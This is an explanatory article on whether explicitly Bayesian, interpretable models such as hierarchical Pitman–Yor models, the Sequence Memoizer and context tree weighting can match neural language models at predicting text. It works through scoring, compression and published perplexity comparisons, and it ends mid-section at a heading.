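# Can explicitly Bayesian, glass-box methods match large language models at predicting text?

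## What is being compared, and how text prediction is scored

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol in a text. The best known are large language models such as GPT and Claude, which are neural networks with billions of numerical parameters. Training gradually adjusts these parameters until the network predicts its training text well. These are black-box models, meaning that anyone with access can run and measure them, but their parameters have no stated meanings. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes this training as the source of the intelligence that other techniques mostly harness, and calls it a "less interpretable process". Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes GPT.

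A glass-box model has parts with stated meanings, so a person can trace how it reached a prediction. An explicitly Bayesian method specifies a set of hypotheses about how text arises, gives each a starting probability (its prior), and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as the text comes in. Some models are both, and the question is whether they can predict ordinary language as well as large neural networks do.

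The question matters to several fields. Cole Wyeth notes in *Paradigms for computation* that some researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment that studies idealised agents mathematically, want to build legible Bayesian learners from the ground up for safety reasons. A trained network keeps learning and inferring while people use it, and Wyeth thinks it is a bad sign for alignment if people can understand that behaviour only indirectly. Wyeth also doubts that a glass-box learner would stay legible as it learned. Cognitive scientists use Bayesian models as theories of how people learn from little evidence, so an accurate predictor explains little to them if they can't read how it works. Statisticians want assumptions stated explicitly so that others can dispute them. Botha (2014) gives a linguistic example in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*. A probabilistic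 model can explicitly encode that the German *Regenschirmhersteller* (umbrella manufacturer) shares its parts with *Regenschirm* (umbrella), while a simpler model treats the two as unrelated symbols.

### Scoring a sentence by hand

Most sentences occur only once, so nobody can estimate a sentence's probability by counting its occurrences. The usual solution is to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, then multiply these probabilities.

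Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 1/16 as the opening word, "really" 1/32 after "I", "like" 1/4 after "I really", and "chocolate" 1/128 after the first three words. The log loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and a lower loss is better. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 4, 5, 2 and 7 bits, for a total of 18 bits and an average of 4.5 bits per word. Raschka, like most neural network researchers, uses natural logarithms, which give the same average as 3.12 nats per word.

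Perplexity is two to the power of the average loss in bits, here 2^4.5, or about 22.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 22.6 words at every step would have the same perplexity.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and it is infinite if that probability was zero. This is a practical problem because new words keep appearing. Botha's example is "unkingly", which an English reader understands at once without having seen it before. A model based purely on counts of past words gives "unkingly" a probability of zero, so its designers have to move some probability from sequences in the training data to unseen ones, which is called smoothing.

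Large language models predict units called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but a rarer one may be split into several, which can make perplexity misleading when models split words differently. If a second model splits "chocolate" into two tokens, with probability 1/64 for the first and 1/2 for the second, the word still takes 6 + 1 = 7 bits and the sentence still takes 18. But the sentence now has five tokens, so the average falls to 3.6 bits and the perplexity nearly halves, to about 12.1, even though the prediction is no better.

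Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, the units computers use to store characters. "I really like chocolate" is 23 bytes long, including spaces, so a total loss of 18 bits gives either model a score of 18/23, or about 0.78 bits per byte.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

If a model predicts a text with a total log loss of 18 bits, a procedure called arithmetic coding can use the model to store that text in about 18 binary digits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has a probability of 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that interval among the possible second letters,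 and "I", which has a probability of 0.6 after "A", gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval again. The finished code is a binary fraction that identifies only the last interval, and for "AIXI" it has seven digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the letters.

The width of the last interval is the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability the model gave to the whole string. Narrower intervals need longer codes. The code length is the total log loss, rounded up, plus one bit. The chocolate sentence takes 19 bits, compared with 184 in ordinary storage. Training a network to minimise log loss is therefore the same as training it to compress. Conversely, a compressor that shrinks a text to ℓ bits implies a probability of 2^−ℓ for that text, so a file compressor such as gzip is also a language model in this sense.

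Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress text. They used enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, split into chunks of 2,048 bytes. Llama 2, a neural model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reduced the text to 8.9% of its original size, while gzip reduced it to 48.1%. A byte has eight bits, so these figures equal 0.71 and 3.85 bits per byte.

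The ranking reverses when the model's own size is counted. Llama 2's seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes, fourteen times the size of the text, and its rate becomes 1,408.9%. A small network with 3.2 million parameters, which Delétang and colleagues had trained on the first tenth of the same text, came to 17.7% with its size included. The raw rate is the relevant one for judging the quality of a finished model's predictions, while the adjusted rate comes closer to measuring how much of the regularity in this particular text the model has explained relative to its size. A third method has the network learn from the text while compressing it, and counts only the training script towards the total. This penalizes large networks less, but the receiver has to repeat all of the training.

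### Bayes' rule on a sequence of words

A Bayesian predictor holds several hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to the next word. It averages these probabilities, weighting each by the current probability of its hypothesis. This average is called the posterior predictive. When the next word arrives, the predictor uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, multiplying each by the probability its hypothesis had given to that word and then rescaling them all to sum to one. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for a whole history: a hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the text so far, divided by the probability the mixture of all the hypotheses gave to that text.

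Suppose a passage begins "The bank was" and could be about a river, a financial firm, or an aircraft in a turn. The next words are "steep and muddy". All three hypotheses give "and" the same probability, so that word doesn't change how likely each hypothesis is.

| Subject | Prior | Probability of "steep" | Weight after "steep" | Probability of "muddy" | Weight after "muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
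| River | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Firm | 0.50 | 0.0156 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Aircraft | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The mixture gives "steep" a probability of 0.195, which is 0.25 × 0.25 plus 0.50 × 0.0156 plus 0.25 × 0.50. The aircraft then becomes the most probable subject, until "muddy" reduces its probability to nearly zero. On the two informative words the mixture loses 2.36 + 4.92 = 7.28 bits. A predictor given the correct subject, the river, from the start would have lost 2 + 3.32 = 5.32 bits. The mixture lost 1.95 bits more because it started out uncertain of the subject (the rounded totals differ by 1.96).

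That cost has a ceiling, and the proof takes two lines. Write P_h(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives to the whole text x, and w_h for its prior weight. The mixture's probability for x is the sum of w_h × P_h(x) over all the hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

P_mix(x) ≥ w_h × P_h(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

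loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log₂(1/w_h).

The river had a prior of 1/4, so the mixture's total loss could never exceed the river's by more than 2 bits, however long the passage. The excess is the base-2 logarithm of the river's posterior weight over its prior weight, here log₂(0.97/0.25), and it approaches 2 bits as the posterior approaches 1.

The ceiling applies to the whole text, not to each word, so the loss is small. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture loses at most 20 bits against the best of them, whether the text is a page or a library. The ceiling doesn't grow with the text because the mixture updates its weights. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) contrasts the Bayesian mixture with a predictor that mixes its hypotheses in the same fixed proportions at every symbol, for which the corresponding bound grows in proportion to the length of the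 text.

A Bayesian mixture's guarantee can be too weak to be useful when its hypotheses are very detailed. Delétang and colleagues describe the limiting case, the Solomonoff predictor, which mixes every predictor that a computer program can express and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. Its total loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits. No computer can run the Solomonoff predictor exactly. If the shortest available description of a network were its 14 gigabytes of parameters, the bound would be 112 billion bits, which is too large to guarantee anything on enwik9, since the raw text is only 8 billion bits.

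### When every hypothesis is wrong

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true source of the text is among the hypotheses. Nobody has written down the true source of English, so we can only compare the mixture with the best hypothesis available. The mixture's probability for a whole text is a weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses give, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the best hypothesis needs one bit per word more than the true source would, the mixture will need at least a million extra bits for a million words.

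More text does not fix this, because the weights usually concentrate on whichever hypothesis has the lowest loss, and that hypothesis can have a posterior close to 1 and still describe the language poorly. In the example above, all three hypotheses assume a single subject throughout. A memoir that moves from a riverbank to a bank loan fits none of them, and the more strongly the earlier text favors the river hypothesis, the longer the mixture takes to recover after the change.

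A wider set of hypotheses fixes this. Genewein and colleagues study predictors for sequences whose statistics change at unannounced points, with document topics as one motivation. One of the Bayesian methods they use, partition tree weighting, averages over many possible divisions of the sequence. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the sequence's length, but the method adds only a logarithmic overhead in time and memory because its designers chose the divisions, and the prior over them, to make the sum easy. Genewein and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian inference is often intractable, so a glass-box modeller needs hypotheses rich enough to contain something close to English, with a structure simple enough to average over.

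### Bayesian and glass-box are separate properties

A model can be Bayesian without being glass-box. A Bayesian neural network, for example, is an ordinary network with a prior over its parameters, and it makes predictions by averaging over the posterior. The averaging adds a measure of uncertainty but doesn't give the parameters a meaning. Still, people often speak as if Bayesian models were inherently readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, mentions a 2005 paper in which Liu and colleagues treat Bayesian neural networks, along with regression trees, as interpretable.

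A plain n-gram table is glass-box but not Bayesian. It predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last n−1 words in the training text. If "the bank was" occurs 200 times and "steep" follows three times, the table gives "steep" a probability of 3/200. Anyone can check this arithmetic, which involves no prior or posterior. A small change can make the method Bayesian. For a text of only two symbols, adding one half to each count gives exactly the posterior predictive under a standard prior, a method known as the KT estimator. Large language models are neither glass-box nor Bayesian by design, although trained transformers, the usual kind of network behind them, can come close to Bayesian predictions.

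"Glass-box" covers both the ability to trace a single prediction and the ability to understand everything the model has learned. As a model grows, its individual predictions can stay easy to trace even when the whole becomes too large to understand. Lipton makes this point with decision trees, which sort a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. The path to one answer may be short even though the tree is enormous. Similarly, a person can quickly look up the row behind any prediction in an n-gram table with billions of rows, but could not read the whole table in a lifetime. Lipton concludes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The design of a large glass-box model can therefore guarantee that each prediction is traceable, but it takes separate evidence to show that a person can understand the whole model.

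### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A lower loss is evidence for a method only if the models are compared on equal terms. Both should be trained on the same text, since a model trained on a thousand times more text has been exposed to more names and phrases, whatever its design. Their losses should be measured on the same tokens or in bits per byte. They should use similar amounts of computation, for both training and prediction, and be tested on the same text, which neither has seen before. The choice of test text also matters, because the usual held-out text mixes many kinds of language and a single average conceals the differences. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a benchmark that measures fit to 546 separate domains.

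The amount of preceding text that each model can use also belongs on the list. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on enwik9 without splitting it into 2,048-byte chunks, the compressed size fell from 48.1% to 32.3% of the original. With LZMA2, a stronger compressor, it fell from 50.0% to 23.0%, less than half the chunked result.

Even the leading AI companies struggle to meet these conditions when they compare models. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The models were all tested on the same text, but their training text and computation differed, and Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against computation. Mowshowitz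 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. It is even less informative to compare a perplexity from an old paper on Bayesian word models with one from a current neural network on different text.

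Comparing methods on equal text and equal computation shows which one learns more from given resources, which is the natural test for a claim about Bayesian inference itself. But part of the case for neural networks is that they can use far more text and computation, and a comparison at a size that suits the slower method will not show this advantage. A glass-box model could predict better than a neural network in every matched comparison on a million words and still predict worse than a network trained on trillions.

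## Hierarchical Pitman–Yor models against early neural language models

In 2009 an explicitly Bayesian model that works entirely from word counts scored better than two neural networks in a published comparison on news text. It grew out of the old practical problem of predicting from an n-gram table when most word sequences never occur in the training text.

### The sparsity of word counts

Researchers on both sides tested their models on a collection of Associated Press (AP) news stories from 1995 and 1996. The collection has 14 million words of training text and a vocabulary of 17,964, which allows about 323 million possible pairs of words and 5.8 trillion triples. Even if no triple were repeated, the training text could contain only about one in 400,000 of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but many are ordinary English that doesn't appear in the training text.

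The frequencies in a trigram table (n = 3) are therefore unreliable, and most of them are zero. Smoothing methods correct them with the frequencies for shorter contexts, which rest on more data. In a simple version for pairs of words, the probability of a word is

λ × (its share of the whole text) + (1 − λ) × (its share of the words that followed the previous word).

Engineers chose the weight λ by cross-validation, predicting each block of the training text from the other blocks and keeping the λ that gave the best predictions. Using separate weights for rare and common contexts improved the results. The main argument for such methods was that they lowered perplexity.

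### Smoothing as the consequence of a prior

MacKay and Bauman Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, looked for a probabilistic model from which smoothing would follow. In their model, each word has its own unknown distribution over the words that can follow it. These distributions are all drawn from a single Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has a mean, m, and a number, α, that sets how closely the draws cluster around m. MacKay and Bauman Peto compare the Dirichlet distribution to a factory that makes biased dice. Every die is different, but the rolls of one die are evidence about the factory, and so about the other dice.

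If word j occurs F_j times in the training text and word i follows it F_ij times, Bayes' rule gives

P(i after j) = (F_ij + α m_i) / (F_j + α).

This is the smoothing formula again, with m_i in place of the word's share of the whole text and λ = α / (F_j + α). With α = 10, m_i supplies half of the prediction after a word seen 10 times and 1% after a word seen 990 times. The separate weights for rare and common contexts now follow from the prior, without cross-validation.

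The mean also differs from the overall word frequencies. MacKay and Bauman Peto illustrate this with a passage that keeps repeating "you see", so that both words occur 11 times. "You" follows many different words, while "see" is common only after "you", so "you" should be more probable after a word that has not appeared before. Ordinary smoothing would give both words the same probability there. The Bayesian model gives "you" the higher probability because m_i depends on how many different words i has followed.

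MacKay and Bauman Peto wanted only to show that the Bayesian approach was feasible. They trained their Dirichlet model on 2 million words of Canadian parliamentary proceedings. On test sentences that were not duplicates of others, it had a perplexity of 89.06, practically tied with the 88.47 for smoothing with 15 cross-validated weights. But the Dirichlet model did badly against better smoothing methods.

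### Customers and tables

A Dirichlet prior produces too few rare words. If the vocabulary is unlimited, the number of distinct words under this prior grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text of a million words has about 1.5 times as many distinct words as one of ten thousand. The vocabulary of real text grows faster. Teh's 2006 paper, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, replaced the Dirichlet distribution with a generalisation of it, the Pitman–Yor process, which has an extra parameter, the discount d, between 0 and 1. The number of distinct words then grows as the length of the text to the power d. With d = 0.5, the text of a million words has about ten times as many distinct words as the shorter one.

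Statisticians explain the Pitman–Yor process by analogy with a Chinese restaurant. In Teh's language model, every context has its own restaurant. Each occurrence of a word after that context is a customer, and each table serves one dish, which stands for a word. A new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of customers already there minus the discount d, or takes a new table with probability proportional to θ + d × (the number of occupied tables), where θ is the strength parameter.

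When a customer takes a new table in the restaurant for "bank was", a second customer enters the restaurant for "was", the same context without its earliest word. The new table gets the same dish as that second customer. If the second customer also takes a new table, a third enters the restaurant for the empty context. A new table there gets its dish from a uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. The hierarchy expresses a belief that the earliest word in a context usually matters least.

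Write c_uw for the number of times word w followed context u, and t_uw for the number of tables serving w there. Without the w, c_u and t_u are the totals over all words. The probability of w after u is then

P_u(w) = (c_uw − d t_uw) / (θ + c_u) + (θ + d t_u) / (θ + c_u) × P_shorter(w).

The left-hand term uses the context's own counts, discounted by d for each table. The right-hand term redistributes what the discounts removed, in proportion to the probabilities in the next shorter context.

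Suppose "bank was" occurs ten times in a small training text, followed by "closed" six times, "open" three times and "steep" once. Let d = 0.75 and θ = 1, and suppose "closed" occupies two tables and the other words one each. The shorter context then has a weight of (1 + 0.75 × 4) / 11 = 0.364. The fifth column uses assumed probabilities after "was".

| Next word | Count | Tables | From own counts | Probability after "was" | Total probability |
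|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 6 | 2 | 4.5/11 = 0.409 | 0.011 | 0.413 |
| open | 3 | 1 | 2.25/11 = 0.205 | 0.022 | 0.213 |
| steep | 1 | 1 | 0.25/11 = 0.0227 | 0.0011 | 0.0231 |
| muddy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |

The model lowers the probability of "steep" from its raw frequency of 0.1 to 0.0231, because a single occurrence is weak evidence. It raises "muddy" from zero to 0.0004. A reader can trace every figure in the last column to particular occurrences in the training text.

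We can observe the customers in the training text but not the tables, which are latent variables. Teh's program samples many seating plans from the posterior and averages their predictions, which takes longer than counting. Each context length has its own d and θ, so a 4-gram model has only eight of these parameters, and they have priors too.

### Kneser–Ney smoothing as a special case

The strongest smoothing methods of the time were versions of the one Kneser and Ney published in 1995. Interpolated Kneser–Ney subtracts a fixed discount from every nonzero count and gives the freed probability to the next shorter context. In that shorter context, it counts how many different words came before a word rather than how often the word occurred. MacKay and Bauman Peto wanted the same correction for "you see".

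Teh (2006), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, showed that the Pitman–Yor formula reduces exactly to this method under two restrictions: θ is zero everywhere, and no word has more than one table in any restaurant. The formula becomes

P_u(w) = max(0, c_uw − d) / c_u + (d t_u / c_u) × P_shorter(w),

where t_u is now simply the number of different words seen after u. The unusual way of counting in shorter contexts follows as well. A word with one table in "bank was" sends exactly one customer to "was", however often it occurred, so "was" receives one customer for each different word that preceded it.

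In the example, "closed" loses its second table. Its own counts now contribute (6 − 0.75) / 10 = 0.525 instead of 0.409, and the weight of the shorter context falls from 0.364 to 0.225. Setting θ to zero does little harm in practice, and Teh got the same results without θ. The limit on tables matters more, because in the full model frequent words tend to occupy more tables, so the total discount rises slowly with the count. Earlier studies of n-gram counts had found that the best discounts behave this way. Modified Kneser–Ney, an improved version, approximates the effect with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more.

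Teh compared the methods on the AP text, after adding the million words of validation text to the 14 million for training.

| Method | Trigram perplexity | 4-gram perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Dirichlet | 140.5 | 136.6 |
| Interpolated Kneser–Ney | 116.7 | 106.1 |
| Pitman–Yor, fully Bayesian | 114.3 | 103.8 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney | 113.6 | 102.4 |
| Pitman–Yor, parameters tuned on held-out text | 113.2 | 101.9 |

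For 4-grams, replacing the Dirichlet prior with the Pitman–Yor prior saved about 0.4 bits per word. The fully Bayesian model beat interpolated Kneser–Ney, which approximates it, but lost to modified Kneser–Ney by 0.02 bits. According to Teh, the model describes language imperfectly, so the parameter values the posterior favours are not the best ones for prediction. When Teh instead set the discounts and strengths by cross-validation, which is not a Bayesian step, the model slightly beat modified Kneser–Ney. Later papers quote that score, 101.9, as the Pitman–Yor model's result, and it is the best-known figure for the method.

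### Contexts of unlimited length

An n-gram model ignores everything before the last n − 1 words, although distant words can matter a great deal. *The Sequence Memoizer* (Wood, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of predicting the word after "United". With no other context, it could easily be "States", "Kingdom" or "Airlines". If the sentence began by saying that cricket and rugby are among the most popular sports in the country, the next word is almost certainly "Kingdom".

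The Sequence Memoizer is Teh's model with no limit on n, so each word can depend on all the text before it. *A Stochastic Memoizer for Sequence Data* (Wood, Archambeau and colleagues, 2009) introduced it and showed how to represent its infinitely many restaurants on a computer. Only contexts that occur in the training text affect its predictions, but their number still grows with the square of the text's length. About 13 million words of the *New York Times* contain 8.2 × 10^13 such contexts.

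Most of these contexts are redundant. Suppose that "was closed by" occurs several times in the training text, but always after "bank". Its restaurant then only connects "bank was closed by" with the shorter context "closed by". The model can skip this restaurant without approximation if θ is zero, by a theorem about Pitman–Yor processes. If the discount is 0.8 for "was closed by" and 0.95 for "bank was closed by", a direct link from "bank was closed by" to "closed by" has a discount of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. After the model removes every such context, at most two contexts remain for each word of text, so memory grows linearly with the length of the text. If the model needs one of the missing restaurants for a new text, a reverse operation reconstructs it.

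The unlimited context improved predictions only modestly. On 4 million words of the *New York Times*, the ordinary Pitman–Yor model approached the Sequence Memoizer's perplexity as n increased. The Sequence Memoizer's practical advantage was needing fewer restaurants than the n-gram model beyond n = 5. On the AP text it reached a perplexity of 96.9, five points lower than the 4-gram model. But a 5-gram model came close to it at every training-set size, so one extra word of context probably accounts for much of that improvement.

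Long contexts help so little because the model can use a context only if exactly the same words occurred in the same order in the training text. In the example above, the word "cricket" would help only if the training text contained the whole sequence from "cricket" to "United". Otherwise the model falls back on the longest ending of the context that did occur there, which might be "in the United".

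### The comparison with neural networks on AP news

The 2009 paper reported a perplexity of 96.9 for the Sequence Memoizer on the AP corpus, compared with two neural results of 109.0 and 112.1. Wood and colleagues said it was the best result they knew of on that corpus. The corpus put their model at a disadvantage because its compilers had replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times with a single "unknown word" symbol, and the Pitman–Yor prior is designed for rare words.

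The 109.0 comes from *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003). According to *Improving a statistical language model by modulating the effects of context words* (Yuecheng, Mnih and Hinton, 2008), it is the score of a neural network averaged with an n-gram model, and the 2003 paper gives no AP score for the network alone. The 112.1 is the score of a single network, which Mnih and Hinton designed mainly for speed in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*. An earlier network of theirs took 6,420 minutes for one pass through the training text because it computed a score for every word in the vocabulary at each step. The new one arranged the words in a binary tree and took 32 minutes.

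The conditions did not match either. Mnih and Hinton give a perplexity of 129.8 for a Kneser–Ney trigram on this corpus, while Teh measured 113.6 for modified Kneser–Ney. Their Kneser–Ney 5-gram, at 123.2, is worse than Teh's 4-gram, at 102.4, even though the 5-gram uses more context. The Bayesian papers added the validation text to the training text, but by Teh's figures another million words lowers the perplexity by only about one point. Something else must have differed, such as the smoothing software or the treatment of the text.

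One way around this is to compare each model with the Kneser–Ney baseline from its own side.

| Model | Perplexity | Kneser–Ney baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Memoizer (Wood and colleagues) | 96.9 | 102.4 (4-gram) | 5% |
| Tree-structured network (Mnih and Hinton) | 112.1 | 123.2 (5-gram) | 9% |
| Network with weighted context (Yuecheng and colleagues) | 104.3 | 123.2 (5-gram) | 15% |
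| The same network averaged with the 5-gram | 91.9 | 123.2 (5-gram) | 25% |

By this measure the networks were already ahead, although a poorly fitted baseline would exaggerate their improvement. But the two networks in the 2009 comparison were not the strongest available. Yuecheng and colleagues had published the last two results in the table a year earlier, and the averaged model's 91.9 beats 96.9 even without adjustment. The comparison supports only the conclusion that a readable Bayesian model was competitive with the neural networks of its day on 15 million words.

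By 2011 the published ranking had changed. In their later paper, Wood and colleagues replaced the 112.1 with a score of 83.9 from another publication by Mnih, Yuecheng and Hinton. They don't specify in their table whether this score is for a network alone or for a network averaged with an n-gram model.

### A billion words

Two years later, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) released a much larger public test in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. It has about 829 million words of news text and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. A Kneser–Ney 5-gram had a perplexity of 67.6 on this test, and the best single system reached 51.3. That system combined a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, with a model that scores short word sequences directly. An average of several models reached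 43.8.

The network trained for 240 hours on 24 processors and the 5-gram for 3 hours on 100, so the network used about 19 times as much processor time. Chelba and colleagues warn that such times depend on the software. Counts remained useful in the averaged model, where two count-based 5-grams had 26% of the weight between them, mostly because of one that uses raw frequencies without discounts.

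Chelba and colleagues list Teh's model among the well-known techniques but did not test it, so Kneser–Ney's result gives only a rough idea of how Bayesian models would do on the benchmark. If the Sequence Memoizer had kept its 5% advantage over Kneser–Ney on AP news, its perplexity would have been about 64. This estimate is probably generous, because the AP baseline was only a 4-gram and the benchmark presents its sentences in random order, so a model with unlimited context gains nothing from looking beyond the current sentence. Larger neural networks have since reduced perplexity on this benchmark much further.

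Memory alone would not have ruled out a Bayesian entry in the benchmark. The Sequence Memoizer stores at most two contexts per word, so it would have needed no more than about 1.7 billion contexts, and the Kneser–Ney model had 1.76 billion parameters. In 2010, Bartlett, Pfau and Wood developed a version that discards some counts to keep memory use constant as the text grows. Wood and colleagues thought this promising for language modelling, but their word-level tests used at most about 15 million words, less than a fiftieth of the benchmark. A larger tree of counts would still have lacked the main advantage of the neural models.

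### Why counts do not carry over to similar words

A neural language model can apply what it has learned about one word to other words with similar uses. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000) designed their network to do this in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. A sentence that is not in the training data gets a high probability if its words resemble those of a sentence that is.

The Pitman–Yor model treats contexts as similar only if they end in the same words. If the training text in the earlier example never contains "embankment was", the model falls back on "was", and the probability of "steep" drops from 0.0231 after "bank was" to 0.0011, a factor of 21. The evidence about banks has no effect because the model treats "bank" and "embankment" as two different symbols.

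Mnih and Hinton built their network from a simpler one, the log-bilinear model, which shows how the transfer works. It represents each word w by a vector r_w, a list of 100 numbers. To make a prediction, it multiplies the vector of each context word by a matrix for that word's position and adds up the results to get a predicted vector r̂. Each candidate word then has a probability proportional to

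exp(r̂ · r_w + b_w),

where b_w reflects how common the word is in general. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the observed text more probable, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, and the vector for "steep" is (1.5, 0.5). If the network predicts the vector (2, 1) after "bank was", the dot product with "steep" is 3.5. If "embankment" has a vector close to that of "bank", the network might predict (1.9, 1.1) after "embankment was", which gives a product of 3.4. Before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to one, "steep" keeps e^−0.1, or about 90%, of the weight it had after "bank was". The training text doesn't need to contain "embankment was steep", or even "embankment was", because other sentences about embankments are enough to place the word near "bank".

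Neural models could also learn which context words to rely on. In the Pitman–Yor model this depends only on position, because the model always drops the earliest word first. Yuecheng and colleagues give the example "was Tuesday . We gathered together", where the words before the full stop matter much less than "We gathered" for predicting "together". They added a small network that weights each context word according to the other words. This reduced the log-bilinear model's perplexity on AP news from 117.0 to 104.3.

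The improvement made the model less readable. The 100 numbers for "bank" let the network use evidence about one word to predict another, but they have no stated meanings. Models that group words into classes are a more readable compromise, because every word in a class shares the same evidence. But as Mnih and Hinton point out, each word typically belongs to exactly one class, which is a very rigid kind of similarity.

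Bayes' rule allows this kind of sharing, and MacKay and Bauman Peto had already proposed priors for it in 1995, partly at Hinton's suggestion. A context might be legalistic or not, for example, and a verb might be likely to come next or not. A model that treats every combination as a separate type needs four types for these two features and 1,024 for ten such features. They suggested describing each context by its individual features instead, so that the number of parameters would grow only in proportion to the number of features. MacKay developed a model of this kind and applied it to the amino acids in proteins.

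## Context tree weighting and the text compression contests

Teh's program had to approximate the Bayesian average by sampling seating plans. For a simpler family of models, a computer can calculate the average exactly, and fast enough to process a long text. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) showed how to do this in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*. They had file compression in mind, so their method appears in a public ranking of compressors, alongside neural networks that learned from the same text.

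### Predicting a bit from counts

In its basic form, context tree weighting predicts strings of zeros and ones. A byte of text is eight such symbols. The simplest hypothesis is that every symbol has the same unknown probability θ of being a one, whatever came before it. The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives θ a Dirichlet prior with both parameters equal to one half. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next symbol is a zero is

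(a + ½) / (a + b + 1).

Three zeros in a row have probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, which multiply to 5/16. The product of the probabilities, written P_e, does not depend on the order of the symbols, so the program only has to store the counts of zeros and ones.

The estimator has to learn θ as it goes, but on a string of n symbols it needs at most ½ log₂ n + 1 more bits than a predictor given the best θ from the start. On a thousand zeros, the difference is about 5.8 bits. A rule that adds one to each count, instead of one half, needs about 10 extra bits on the same string, and Willems and colleagues note that no bound of this kind holds for it.

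### Averaging over every tree

In real text, the next symbol depends on earlier ones. A context tree specifies how many earlier symbols matter, depending on what they are. For example, a tree might use only the last symbol if it is a one, but the last two if the last is a zero. This gives three contexts, 1, 00 and 10 (with the most recent symbol on the right), each with its own θ.

Nobody knows the best tree in advance, so the method averages over all trees up to a chosen depth D. There are 2 trees of depth 1 or less, 5 at depth 2, 26 at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and about 2 × 10^45 at depth 8. A recursion makes the sum manageable. For each context s, the program counts the zeros and ones that followed it, calculates P_e(s) from the counts, and then calculates a weighted probability:

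P_w(s) = ½ P_e(s) + ½ P_w(0s) × P_w(1s).

Here 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one symbol further back than s. The first half of the formula covers the trees that stop at s, and the second half covers those that extend further back. At depth D the trees extend no further, so P_w equals P_e. P_w for the empty context is the probability the method assigns to the whole string.

Take the string 010101, preceded by a one, with D = 1.

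| Context | Zeros that followed | Ones that followed | P_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 3 | 5/1024 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5/16 |

The string's probability is

½ × 5/1024 + ½ × 5/16 × 5/16 = 5/2048 + 100/2048 = 105/2048,

which is a loss of 4.29 bits, compared with 6 bits for storing the string directly. The two terms also give the posterior. The tree that looks back one symbol has 100/105 of the weight, or 95%. It gives a zero as the next symbol a probability of (3 + ½)/(3 + 1) = 7/8, while the tree without context gives it 1/2. The weighted average is exactly 6/7.

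With D = 2, the formula for the empty context contains two more half-and-half sums, one for each possible previous symbol. Multiplying out gives five terms, one for each tree. The tree without context has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. The recursion is therefore only a faster way to calculate a Bayesian sum over the trees, with a prior that halves a tree's weight for every decision to stop or to look further back.

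At depth D, a new symbol affects only the D + 1 contexts that match the symbols just before it. At depth 8, updating these nine contexts updates the program's average over all 2 × 10^45 trees. Time and memory grow in proportion to the length of the text. The model is a glass box because every number in it is a count, a KT probability or an average of the two halves.

### What the loss bound covers

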